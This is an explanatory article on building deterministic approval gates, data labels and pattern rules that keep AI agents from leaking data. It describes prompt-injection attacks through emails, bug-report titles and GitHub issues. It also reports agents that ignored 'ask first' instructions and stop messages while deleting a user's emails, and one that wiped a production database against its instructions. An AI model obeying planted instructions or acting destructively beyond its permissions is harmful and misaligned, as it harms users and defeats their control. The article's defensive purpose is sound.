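# Approval queues and pattern rules for AI agents: how to build a gate that a person can audit

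## What an approval gate does, and why an instruction to the agent is not enough

An approval gate is ordinary code that sits between an AI agent and everything the agent can reach. When the agent tries to move data, the gate allows the transfer, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. People build such gates because an agent that reads private mail, opens web pages and makes payments can send information where it should not go, and because telling the agent to be careful has proved a weak safeguard.

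An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which might read a mailbox, search the web or draft a payment. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `send_email` with an address, a subject line and an attachment. Other software then runs the call.

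Many agents find and use their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how the application that hosts the agent connects to one or more tool servers, requests a list of the tools each one offers, and later sends its calls. A proxy on that connection can inspect every call, then forward it or stop it. A gate belongs in the same place, after the model makes its request and before any tool runs.

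### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A language model reads its user's request, emails and web pages as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions have the user's authority. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", gives an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A stranger sends Simon an email addressed to his assistant, claiming that Simon wants his password reset emails forwarded to the sender and then deleted. The attacker needs only Simon's email address to try this, not a stolen password or malware.

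Attackers have done this outside the laboratory. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline, drawing on findings by the security firm grith.ai. Cline's makers used a model to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and nothing checked the titles for hostile text. In January 2026 an attacker filed one whose title resembled a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get that package into an official update, which put a second agent with full access to the machine on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

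An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Without private data, there is nothing to steal; without content written by outsiders, the attacker has no way to instruct the agent; and without a way to send information out, the agent can't pass the data to the attacker.

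A single tool often supplies more than one ingredient. A mailbox holds private information, receives messages from strangers, and can send messages out. Willison's other example is an MCP tool for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read issues that anyone may post, open the owner's private repositories, and publish proposed changes that the attacker could then read. It is also easy to overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. For example, an agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen text into that address.

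Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether. That advice is sound where the owner can do without one of the ingredients. An assistant that handles a firm's invoices needs them all, because it has to read what strangers send and act on private accounts. The remaining option is to divide the data and tools into separate compartments, such as office mail and bank access, and to control the flows, which are movements of data from one compartment to another or to an outside party.

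### Telling the agent to ask first

The simplest control is an instruction telling the agent to ask before it does anything. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment research at Meta, reported that such an instruction had failed to restrain OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had told it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. Her screenshot shows that she sent four messages within four minutes, from a question about what was going on to "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

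Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while a conference speaker quoted in Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, claimed that Yue lost her entire inbox. One command visible in the screenshot targeted emails older than 15 February that were not on a keep list, which fits the smaller figure better.

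Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same instruction had worked for some time on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which agent software shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model. She wrote that her instruction was lost in the shortening. If she is right, that would explain the deletions, but it less obviously explains the ignored messages, which arrived afterwards. Perhaps the agent did not process them until its loop of commands had finished. No attacker was involved. The instruction was just part of the conversation text, so it worked only as long as the software kept it and the model gave it weight.

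*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) lists this case with several others. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its standing instructions prohibited destructive operations.

A better model would surely help, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone can never turn an instruction into a guarantee, because the model's input holds no unforgeable record of where each part came from. Even the markers that separate the operator's instructions from the user's are text, and an attacker can imitate them. From this they derive a theorem: if a system tells commands from data by content alone, there is some hostile text that it will treat as a trusted command with nonzero probability. They extend the point to any second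 model that screens the same text for attacks.

The proof is only a sketch, and "above zero" could still mean failures too rare to matter. Bhattarai and Vu say they are not predicting that every deployment will be compromised. The argument still has force because attackers can try again. Willison complains that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks. If twenty attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past such a filter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better.

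Database programmers faced the same difficulty with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Filters for suspicious wording reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The lasting fix was to send commands and data separately, so that the database treats the visitor's text only as data.

### A check outside the model

For agents, Bhattarai and Vu propose a similar separation in three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed list of types. A checker that contains no language model then decides whether to allow it, using facts such as who the user is and how the data is labeled. If the checker allows the action, trusted code turns the proposal into a real tool call. A hostile email may still lead the model to propose something very harmful, but its arguments have no effect on the checker.

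They note two limits. The checker prevents only forbidden actions, so someone with permission to send mail can still send a harmful message, and it governs only the tools that the builder has routed through it. The second limit matters in Yue's case. Her screenshot shows the agent working through typed terminal commands, so a check attached only to a mail tool would have missed the deletions. Deleting an email also isn't a flow, because it doesn't move data anywhere, so an owner who fears deletion has to put destructive calls under the gate too. If the gate had covered both terminal commands and deletions, a rule requiring a person to approve every deletion would have survived compaction, because the rule would never have been part of the conversation.

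The idea goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances might share one computer. The panel worried that a malicious user with legitimate access would write programs to reach material he was not cleared for. Its answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of the uses its user is authorized to make. The list is in effect a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism, which still serve as a test when someone audits a gate. The panel's concern applies well to agents, because an agent manipulated by a hostile email is a program with legitimate access that is acting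 for an attacker.

A reference monitor permits or refuses a request, whereas a military "guard" can hold a message for a person to decide on. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, a 1980 paper by Walker from the US Department of Defense, describes a guard planned to sit between two databases at different levels of secrecy. Queries from the lower system pass through the guard to the higher one. The replies might contain secrets, so an operator or a program first removes what should not leave, and the guard then presents the result to a Security Watch Officer, who determines its classification. If the lower system may hold material of that class, the reply goes out. Otherwise, it goes back for more cleaning. In Walker's account, the officer's review applies to the replies, not the queries. The paper presents the guard as a promising use for an operating system still under construction,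 so it is evidence of the design but not of how well officers performed.

A gate for an AI agent combines pattern rules with an approval queue. It is code outside the model that checks every action and returns allow, ask or deny. "Ask" refers the action to a person, because rules can't settle every case. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to delete all temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the owner works, which no list of forbidden commands can capture and the owner's request often doesn't mention.

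The parts of a gate are already common in products. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. In 16 of them, users could set the scope of the agent's work, for example which folders or network addresses it may touch; 15 asked for approval while running; and 14 accepted written policies. None let users label data or sources as trusted or untrusted. Wang and colleagues overreach when they read these counts as a natural experiment in which independent companies discovered that human participation is more reliable than automatic judgement. The counts record what companies ship, and a confirmation prompt is far easier to ship than a system that tracks where each piece of data came from. The industry may also be moving away from human approval. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans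 of its coding agent Claude Code. In this mode, a model reviews actions in place of the user.

The figure for written policies also overstates how much is enforced. Wang and colleagues point out that many of these policies are plain-language files that the agent reads and is supposed to obey, like Yue's instruction. Some products also have rules that the application itself enforces, such as the allow, ask and deny rules that Yan notes in Claude Code. A buyer who reads "supports policies" on a product page can't tell which kind the product offers.

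### One tool call through the gate

The numbers from here on come from an invented example. A small accounting firm runs a bookkeeping assistant with four compartments: client files, office mail, the bank and the open web. On an ordinary day the assistant proposes 120 flows.

| Flow | From | To | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement sent to the client it concerns | client files | outside party | 60 |
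| Web lookup using words from a mail | office mail | open web | 30 |
| Draft payment based on a mailed invoice | office mail | bank | 20 |
| One-off flows of no regular kind | varies | varies | 10 |

All three of Willison's ingredients are present. The client files and the mail are private, anybody can write to the office, and each row of the table is a possible way for private data to leave. Even a search query built from a client's mail gives part of that mail to whoever runs the search engine, though lookups seem the most harmless of the actions.

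Suppose the assistant has finished the monthly statement for a client, a joinery business, and calls the mail tool with an address and the statement attached. The gate intercepts the call before anything is sent. It identifies the source as the client files and the destination as an outside party. Then it checks the data's labels, which record who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. The statement's label lists the joinery business and the accountants as readers. If the assistant had included figures from another client's file, the label would have changed too. Next, the gate checks its pattern rules. A pattern rule is a stored rule that decides every flow matching its description without asking again. This firm has one that allows a statement to go to the client it concerns, at the address in the client register. The address matches, so the gate allows the call and the mail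 is sent. The gate then stores a decision record with the request, the rule that decided it and the result.

In a second case, only one argument differs, the address. The assistant has used a new address from a mail that arrived that morning, apparently from the joinery business. The source and the label are as before, but the address is not in the register and no rule covers the flow, so the gate returns "ask". The flow becomes a request and joins the approval queue, the list of requests waiting for a decision. The new address may be genuine, or it may belong to a thief. The gate cannot determine which, but a bookkeeper can phone the business to check. If the assistant tries to mail out the firm's bank password, a rule against it returns "deny" at once, and no one has to review it.

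The gate is deterministic, so the same request, rules and recorded state always produce the same answer. An email's friendly tone does not affect that answer, and neither do the assistant's reasons for believing the email.

Li and colleagues have built a similar gate for MCP tools, called ConLeash. It intercepts each call and identifies four properties: what the call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what effects the call has. ConLeash allows calls within limits the user has already approved, blocks calls that break a fixed prohibition regardless of earlier approvals, and asks the user about the rest. The check added only 8.2 milliseconds per step, so accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. In 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 tool calls, ConLeash missed 13 of the 291 calls that overstepped an approved limit. Making a gate deterministic doesn't prevent such mistakes,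 because a gate that misidentifies where a piece of data came from will repeat the mistake each time it checks the same case.

The other worry is the number of requests. If the accounting firm switched its gate on with no pattern rules, each of the assistant's 120 daily flows would need approval. That is one request every four minutes over an eight-hour day, and half would be for statements going to the clients they concern.

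## Dividing data into compartments and deciding which flows need a person

The labels on the firm's data can cut that number before the owner writes rules for specific flows. Half of the firm's flows carry a document to someone already entitled to read it, and a gate that has the list of readers can release those without a person's approval. Security researchers call this information-flow control. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, recommends it to any builder who can adopt only one advanced mechanism.

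### Listing and labeling what the agent can reach

The first step is to list every source the agent can read and every destination it can write to. The tools on each MCP server are a good starting point, and a tool that both reads and writes, such as a mailbox, goes on the list twice. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) draws such a list as a graph, where users, tools, files and web pages are points and arrows show who may access or influence what. For example, user A has an arrow to her own calendar but not to user B's. The agent has its own arrows too. The graph makes it easier to spot an overlooked route, such as a search box that passes its query to an outside company, because the route appears as an arrow nobody meant to allow.

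Next, the owner groups the entries into compartments. Sources belong together if the same people may read them and the same people can add to them. Coarse groups are less work but cause more mistakes. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes an extremely coarse scheme, a gateway called SAMOS that labels tools instead of data. Each tool gets a "high" or "low" mark for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for where it writes. No single mark is right for a tool that opens both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the confidentiality of each result or splitting it into a public tool and a private one. A mail tool is even harder to label because every message has its own readers.

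Labeling means answering two separate questions about each kind of data: who may read it, and who could have written it? GitHub's labels for its own MCP server are a good model. The documentation of the label package, pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, gives a reason for each choice:

- Files in a public repository are public and untrusted, because any outsider can contribute text through a proposed change. In a private repository they are private and trusted, because only collaborators can add to them.
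- Issues are untrusted everywhere, even in private repositories.
- The list of a repository's collaborators is trusted, because GitHub maintains it, but always private, even when the repository is public.
- Security alerts are private and untrusted, since they quote code and advisory text that an attacker may have written.

The container is clearly a poor guide to the label. A public repository holds some private data, and a private one holds text that no agent should obey. The same is true at the accounting firm, whose labels might look like this:

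| Compartment | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Client files | the accountants and the client concerned | yes, if an accountant entered or checked the data |
| Office mail | the sender and recipients of each message | no |
| Bank | the accountants | balances yes, payment references no |
| Open web | anyone | no |

Payment references are untrusted because anyone who sends the firm a cent can write one. The condition on client files is there for a similar reason. If a document's label depended only on its folder, an attachment from a stranger's email would become trusted when the assistant saved it into a client's folder, even if nobody had looked at it. Each document therefore has to keep its label when the assistant saves it somewhere else.

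*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a store that labels each sensitive record with the person it concerns, its category and the people authorized to receive it. The person concerned can enter these labels by hand, or the system can infer them from contact lists and existing access permissions. Existing permissions are often too broad, however, and a gate that copies them will authorize the same unnecessary recipients.

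Finally, the owner decides which flows are allowed freely, which are forbidden and which need a person's approval. For tools that have no labels yet, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* proposes a rough first sort based on hints that MCP lets tool makers attach. A tool that only reads, and only from a closed system, can run freely. One that reads from the open web can run if its arguments contain only public data, because the arguments go out with the request. A destructive tool may always need a person's approval. Because the sort relies on the tool makers' hints, a wrong hint can put a tool in the wrong group.

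### How labels combine

Agents mostly summarize, compare and rewrite what they read, so the gate needs a rule for labeling each result. The usual rule is conservative: only people who may read every source may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any source was.

*APPA* (2026) writes this as a single formula. If one piece of data has readers R and trust level t, and another has R′ and t′, then data derived from both has the label

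(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The two halves of the label come from older computer security models. As *SPA* (2026) recounts, the Bell–LaPadula model keeps secrets from unauthorized people, and the Biba model keeps unreliable data away from actions that need reliable data.

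The rule ignores how much of each source ended up in the result. It is easy to trace which figures a program used when it adds two columns, but very hard to tell which parts of the input a language model used. The gate therefore assumes that the model used everything.

Microsoft's example shows the rule catching a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't supposed to see them yet. An agent trying to be helpful might well answer Marco's question. Once it has read both emails, however, whatever it writes has the readers

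{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco isn't on the list, so the gate blocks the reply to him unless a person approves it. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out without approval.

The same calculation holds back a reply to Priya, even one that contains nothing from Marco's email, because she isn't on the list {Alex} either.

### Two policies for deciding on a call

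Labels describe data, and policies turn those labels into decisions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft agent with two basic policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, Microsoft's successor to FIDES, which uses the same two policies. Both agents keep a context label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read so far in the task, and a separate label for each argument of a tool call.

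The trusted-action policy covers payments, deletions and other calls with consequences. It allows a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context and any argument that steers the action, such as the recipient of a payment, is also trusted. An instruction hidden in an email can't trigger such a call unnoticed, because reading the email makes the context untrusted.

The permitted-flow policy applies to calls that send data out. It allows a call only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

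Permitted flow alone limits what an attacker can steal but doesn't stop prompt injection. A hostile email could still make the firm's assistant send a client an absurd message, as long as the message contained only data that the client may read. Trusted action alone lets private data go to anyone when the context is trusted. Costa and colleagues accept this because they presume that a release is intentional if the context contains no text from a stranger. Researchers use the term "declassification" for releasing data to people outside its permitted readers.

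Prudentia lets a sending tool run if either policy is satisfied, as does Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a team channel. This is convenient, but it relies on the model having understood the request. If Alex tells the agent to send the figures to Marco in finance and it picks the Marco in sales, the email still goes out because the context is trusted. An owner worried about such mistakes can require permitted flow for all outgoing data and refer the exceptions to a person.

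The accounting firm takes this stricter line, and requires a trusted action for payments. Its 120 daily flows then divide as follows:

| Flow | Per day | What the labels show | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement sent to the client it concerns | 60 | the client is a reader | allow |
| Web lookup using words from a mail | 30 | the search company is not a reader | ask |
| Draft payment based on a mailed invoice | 20 | the invoice is untrusted | ask |
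| One-off flows of no regular kind | 10 | one policy or the other fails | ask |

The labels let the 60 statements skip the approval queue, which leaves 60 requests, or one every eight minutes. The earlier rule for statements is the permitted-flow policy applied to one kind of document. The client register still matters because it links an email address to a client. Sending the bank password to anyone outside the firm remains forbidden, even with approval.

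Both policies track data that the agent copies or rewrites, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's behavior. Suppose the assistant reads a client's accounts and then looks up insolvency lawyers if the client is in debt, or tax advisers if it isn't. The query may contain nothing from the accounts, yet the search company can guess whether the client is in debt. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave such leaks out of scope. To prevent them, the gate would have to block nearly every call with a publicly visible effect once the agent had read anything private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agent programs, objects that tracking only data protects least where data and control are interchangeable, and that leaks through control can be made efficient there. For a small firm the risk is probably tolerable, because an attacker would need both to steer the agent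 and to watch its outside activity.

### Label creep

Under the combining rule, a label can only become stricter as the agent reads more, an effect called label creep. For example, if the assistant opens a supplier's untrusted web page to check a phone number, its context becomes untrusted too. Every payment for the rest of the session then needs a person's approval, even one that an accountant typed in herself.

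Reader lists shrink in the same way. After the assistant has read two clients' files, only the accountants may read what it writes, so neither client can receive a statement. The firm therefore gets its 60 free statements only if the assistant prepares each one without another client's data in its context. Starting a new session for each client is the easiest way to ensure that.

Spreading the work over several agents helps for the same reason. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested this in a simulation that involved no language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, assigned the calls to different agents, marked some as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing communication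 through a central coordinator raised this share about 5 percentage points above the ideal layout, in which agents that need each other's results communicate directly. Using more agents lowered the share, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Concentrating the sensitive tools in particular agents also lowered the share.

No layout eliminated label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels. Their simulation had no way to relax them, so it shows what compartments can achieve by themselves.

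### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

FIDES prevents much of the creep by hiding some data from the model. When a tool returns data that would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and ordinary code fills in the contents when the call runs.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send the top three emails in a mailbox to someone as a Slack message. An ordinary agent reads the emails first, so its context is already untrusted when it sends the message. An agent that uses variables calls `read_emails`, receives the variable name `#read_emails_0`, and calls `send_message` with that name as the text. The model that chooses the actions never reads the emails, so its decision to send and its choice of recipient depend only on the user's request, even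 if the emails contain hostile instructions.

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES gives them to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable. An instruction in an email may corrupt the summary but can't trigger a tool call. Willison proposed dividing the work this way in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern.

The main model sometimes needs a little information about the contents to continue. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and record the restriction in the label. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject free text, because an attacker can do much less with one bit. The remaining risk depends on the question. An untrusted document can safely determine the answer to "Is this invoice in English?", but if the question is "Should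 we pay this invoice?", whoever wrote the document could decide whether the invoice is paid.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks. No attack succeeded with the policies switched on, but practical attacks worked against every design, including FIDES, when they were off. Variables therefore can't replace a gate, although they make it less obstructive.

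Another approach is to work out which inputs the model actually used and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) does this statistically. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small model, it removed 50.0% of the label creep at an episode miss rate of 3.9%, where a miss means that the gate loses a label it needed. Almost all the attack cases in the test kept their labels. Accepting some misses to reduce label creep may be reasonable for web lookups, but for bank access it gives up the certainty that a gate in code is meant to provide.

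### Endorsing a source once

Some tasks can't be done while the contents are hidden from the agent. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The agent has to read the list to plan the actions, but reading it makes the context untrusted, so the user has to approve ten calls one at a time.

Prudentia offers endorsement instead. When the agent needs to read the email, it can ask the user to vouch for it. If the user agrees, the email's label changes to trusted, the context stays trusted, and the ten actions go ahead without further requests.

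Endorsing a text carries more responsibility than approving a call, because an approval covers one action, with its recipient and amount in view, while an endorsement covers the whole text, including any line the person skimmed, and every action the agent later bases on it. If an attacker wrote item seven, the trusted-action policy will no longer catch it. Because Prudentia lets data leave whenever the context is trusted, endorsing an email also removes the reader check from later sends, which the user may not realize. Under the accounting firm's stricter policy, the reader check would remain.

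For a short list from a known colleague, one careful reading may protect the user better than ten hurried approvals. This is less likely to hold for a forty-page document from outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that proof of origin, such as a digital signature on technical documentation, could help with such decisions. A signature on an invoice would show who sent it, but not whether the amount is right.

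Kolluri and colleagues considered a matching option for secrets, which would let the user declassify a whole document at once, but rejected it. Whether releasing private information is appropriate depends on the recipient and the occasion, so they leave those decisions to approvals of individual calls.

The agent doesn't have to request endorsement every time. In one test run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The agent read the calendar entries and an email without endorsement because it only had to report back, which required no consequential calls, so the user saw no requests. But the mailbox search had also returned an email from an AOL address with a similar name, and if the agent had taken the link from that email, the gate would not have stopped it. FIDES and Prudentia treat an answer to the user as harmless, so neither protects someone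 who clicks on a bad link in it.

### How many requests the labels save

To measure the savings, Kolluri and colleagues count human-in-the-loop (HITL) interventions, the times a person has to step in. The HITL load is the total number of interventions across all the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with zero, two and five interventions, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 7, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@2 is 50%.

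They compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action. The second design adds labels and policies, so that only calls that fail a policy need approval. FIDES also hides content in variables. Prudentia goes further by telling the model what the labels and policies are, so that it can plan around them, and by allowing endorsement. These are the averages over five runs with two of the models:

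| Agent | HITL load, o3-mini | TCR@0, o3-mini | HITL load, GPT-5 | TCR@0, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, basic labels cut interventions by a third, and the agent completed the same number of tasks overall. Most of the remaining reduction came from hiding content. The difference in human workload between FIDES and Prudentia is small enough to be noise, although Prudentia finished more tasks unaided. With GPT-5, a stronger model, Prudentia's lead is much larger. Knowing the policies seems to help an agent most when its model is good at planning.

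Results with the older GPT-4o were similar. Prudentia had a load of 23.8, against 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without help. But FIDES's low load makes it look better than it was, because the measure leaves out failed tasks. FIDES finished only 56.3% of the tasks even with unlimited interventions, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent. An agent can lower its load by failing at the tasks that need a person, so neither load means much without the completion rate.

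Prudentia also uses more computation. On the banking tasks with GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 cents, compared with about 0.4 cents for basic labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost, and in most offices an interruption would cost more than a few cents in staff time.

The larger limitation is that no people took part in the experiment. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would allow every harmless one and stop every attack. This measures how often the gate would interrupt someone, not how well that person would decide. It also counts every interruption equally, whether the person would have to read a whole email or glance at one address. The models tested, including GPT-5, are all old by now, but the trend from o3-mini to GPT-5 gives no reason to think that newer models would benefit less.

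### Labels in released software

When Wang and colleagues surveyed production agents in April 2026, none let users label data as trusted or untrusted. GitHub has since published a package for labelling data, and pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) dates an early version to 18 May. The GitHub server attaches labels to its results if the owner switches the feature on. Because the package only defines the labels, the software that runs the agent has to enforce them.

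GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting for this, `FIDES_IFC=true`. It keeps a context label and so far checks only some of the GitHub server's tools, and none from other servers. With labels from both sides, it can stop the attack Willison described, in which an attacker uses a public issue to trick an agent into publishing private code. Reading the issue marks the context as untrusted, reading the code marks it as private, and a policy forbids posting publicly from a context with both labels.

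Developers who build their own agents have more options. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 20 May 2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for writing agents. This version includes labels, policy checks, variables and the quarantined model, and so far works only in Python. Depending on the settings, a call that breaks a policy either fails or becomes a request for approval. Microsoft acknowledges that label creep remains and that the approval prompts are coarse.

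These tools mostly make labels available to developers. Someone who buys a finished assistant will still struggle to find a setting that marks a mailbox as untrusted.

A builder should also check how the gate treats output from a tool that nobody labeled. Microsoft's announcement lists the default as trusted and public. Its later documentation lists it as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. The later default does fail closed for trust, but not for secrecy. If the accounting firm forgot to label its client-file tool, the gate would treat every client's accounts as public and let the assistant send them anywhere. The builder can change the default, and should make it private for an office full of private records. A wrong label does the same damage as a missing one, so any audit of the gate should include the labels.

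The framework also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. It is the sensible way to begin, because the owner can compare the flows that would have needed approval with the ones she expected. At the accounting firm, the trial should find about 60 flows a day that would have needed approval, half of them web lookups.

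## Writing pattern rules that release recurring flows

With labels alone, the accounting firm still has 60 requests a day, 50 of which are web lookups or payments for mailed invoices. Pattern rules can release most of these 50. Each rule is a standing exception to the labels, so the owner must accept every flow it could admit, not only the ones she had in mind when she wrote it.

### What a rule should fix

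If a rule leaves something open, an attacker who steers the agent can choose it. A careful rule fixes six things:

- The source, meaning the compartment the data come from. A payment based on an invoice in the office mail carries a different risk from one based on a web page.
- The destination, as an account number, an email address or a host name. The name printed on an invoice is no use here, because whoever wrote the invoice chose it.
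- The operation. Permission to "use the bank tool" might cover adding a payee as well as paying one.
- The form of the data, such as an entry from a list, a number in a range or one type of document. Free text can hold anything.
- The amount or rate, both for a single call and for a period. Without a limit for the period, an agent can repeat a small payment all night.
- An end date. Suppliers close accounts and clients leave, and renewing an expired rule takes only one new decision.

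Few products cover the whole list. The rule formats of the three coding agents discussed below have no field for a daily total or an end date, so an owner who wants either has to add her own code.

### From a tool call to an answer

Suppose the assistant tries to pay a stationery supplier €180 for an invoice that came by mail. The gate first converts the tool call to a standard form. It writes the amount in cents, strips the spaces from the account number, and fills in defaults for any arguments the assistant left out. Without this step, the same payment written in two ways could get two different decisions.

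In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a rule matches can depend on such details. Its rules for web addresses ignore capitalization and a trailing dot, but its deny rules for individual arguments are more literal. According to the documentation, a rule that forbids a model by its short name doesn't match a call that uses the full name. A rule covering every value of an argument doesn't match a call that omits the argument, even if the tool then applies a default that the owner wanted to forbid.

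File names need similar care because a symbolic link is a file name that leads to another file. Claude Code checks both the requested name and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. When a tool then opens an approved file, it checks that the name still leads to the same place. Likewise, a payment gate should send the bank the standard form it checked rather than the assistant's original text, which the bank might read differently.

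Some requests can't be handled this way. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that turns each shell command into a record of the action, the objects it affects and where those objects really are. If a command contains a construct whose effects the gate can't list in advance, the gate marks the command undecidable. Jing's tests also exposed a mistake in how commands were turned into records. Two components that produced the same kind of record used one field to mean different things, so the same request got opposite answers depending on which component had handled it.

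Next, the gate compares the standard form with each rule, field by field. An allow rule should match only if every field matches and the call has no arguments that the rule doesn't mention. Otherwise, if an update to the bank's software added an optional second payee, the old rule would release payments to that payee too.

If several rules match and give different answers, the gate needs a fixed way to choose among them. If none match, it needs a default, which for most approval gates is to ask a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a standard design that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends the remaining actions to a person.

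A default of "ask" needs someone to answer. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, a rule that requires the user's confirmation becomes a refusal when the agent runs without a user present, according to Google's *Policy engine*. This is safe, but if an owner tests her rules at her desk and then schedules the agent overnight, it will get less done.

### When two rules disagree

Qubes OS is an operating system that keeps each compartment in its own virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own files and programs. Its users have been writing allow, ask and deny rules between compartments since before AI agents existed. Qubes OS's *RPC policies* gives this example for copying files:

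| Row | Source | Destination | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `@tag:work` | `@default` | `ask` |
| 2 | `@tag:work` | `@tag:work` | `allow` |
| 3 | `@tag:work` | `@anyvm` | `deny` |
| 4 | `@anyvm` | `@tag:work` | `deny` |
| 5 | `@anyvm` | `@anyvm` | `ask` |

`@tag:work` covers every VM that the owner has tagged as work, and `@anyvm` covers all VMs except the one that administers the system. `@default` stands for a request that names no destination. Under row 1, the user then picks one from a window that offers only the destinations the policy permits.

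The system reads the rows from the top and stops at the first match. Rows 2 and 3 contradict each other on purpose. If one work VM tries to copy a file to another, both rows match, but the system reaches row 2 first and allows the copy. Row 3 stops work files from going anywhere else.

Claude Code resolves conflicts differently. It checks all deny rules first, then all ask rules, then all allow rules, whatever order the owner wrote them in and however specific they are. Under that method, the same two Qubes rows would forbid the copy:

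| Method | Row 2 written first | Row 3 written first |
|---|---|---|
| First match | allow | deny |
| Deny wins | deny | deny |

First-match ordering makes exceptions easy to write, but a misplaced line can cancel a prohibition. If someone adds a broad allow rule at the top of the file, every deny rule below it that covers the same flows stops working, even though its text hasn't changed. A person checking one prohibition therefore has to read every line above it. With deny-wins, she can read the deny rules alone, because no allow rule can override them. Deny-wins is the better choice for a gate that somebody has to audit, and the accounting firm uses it.

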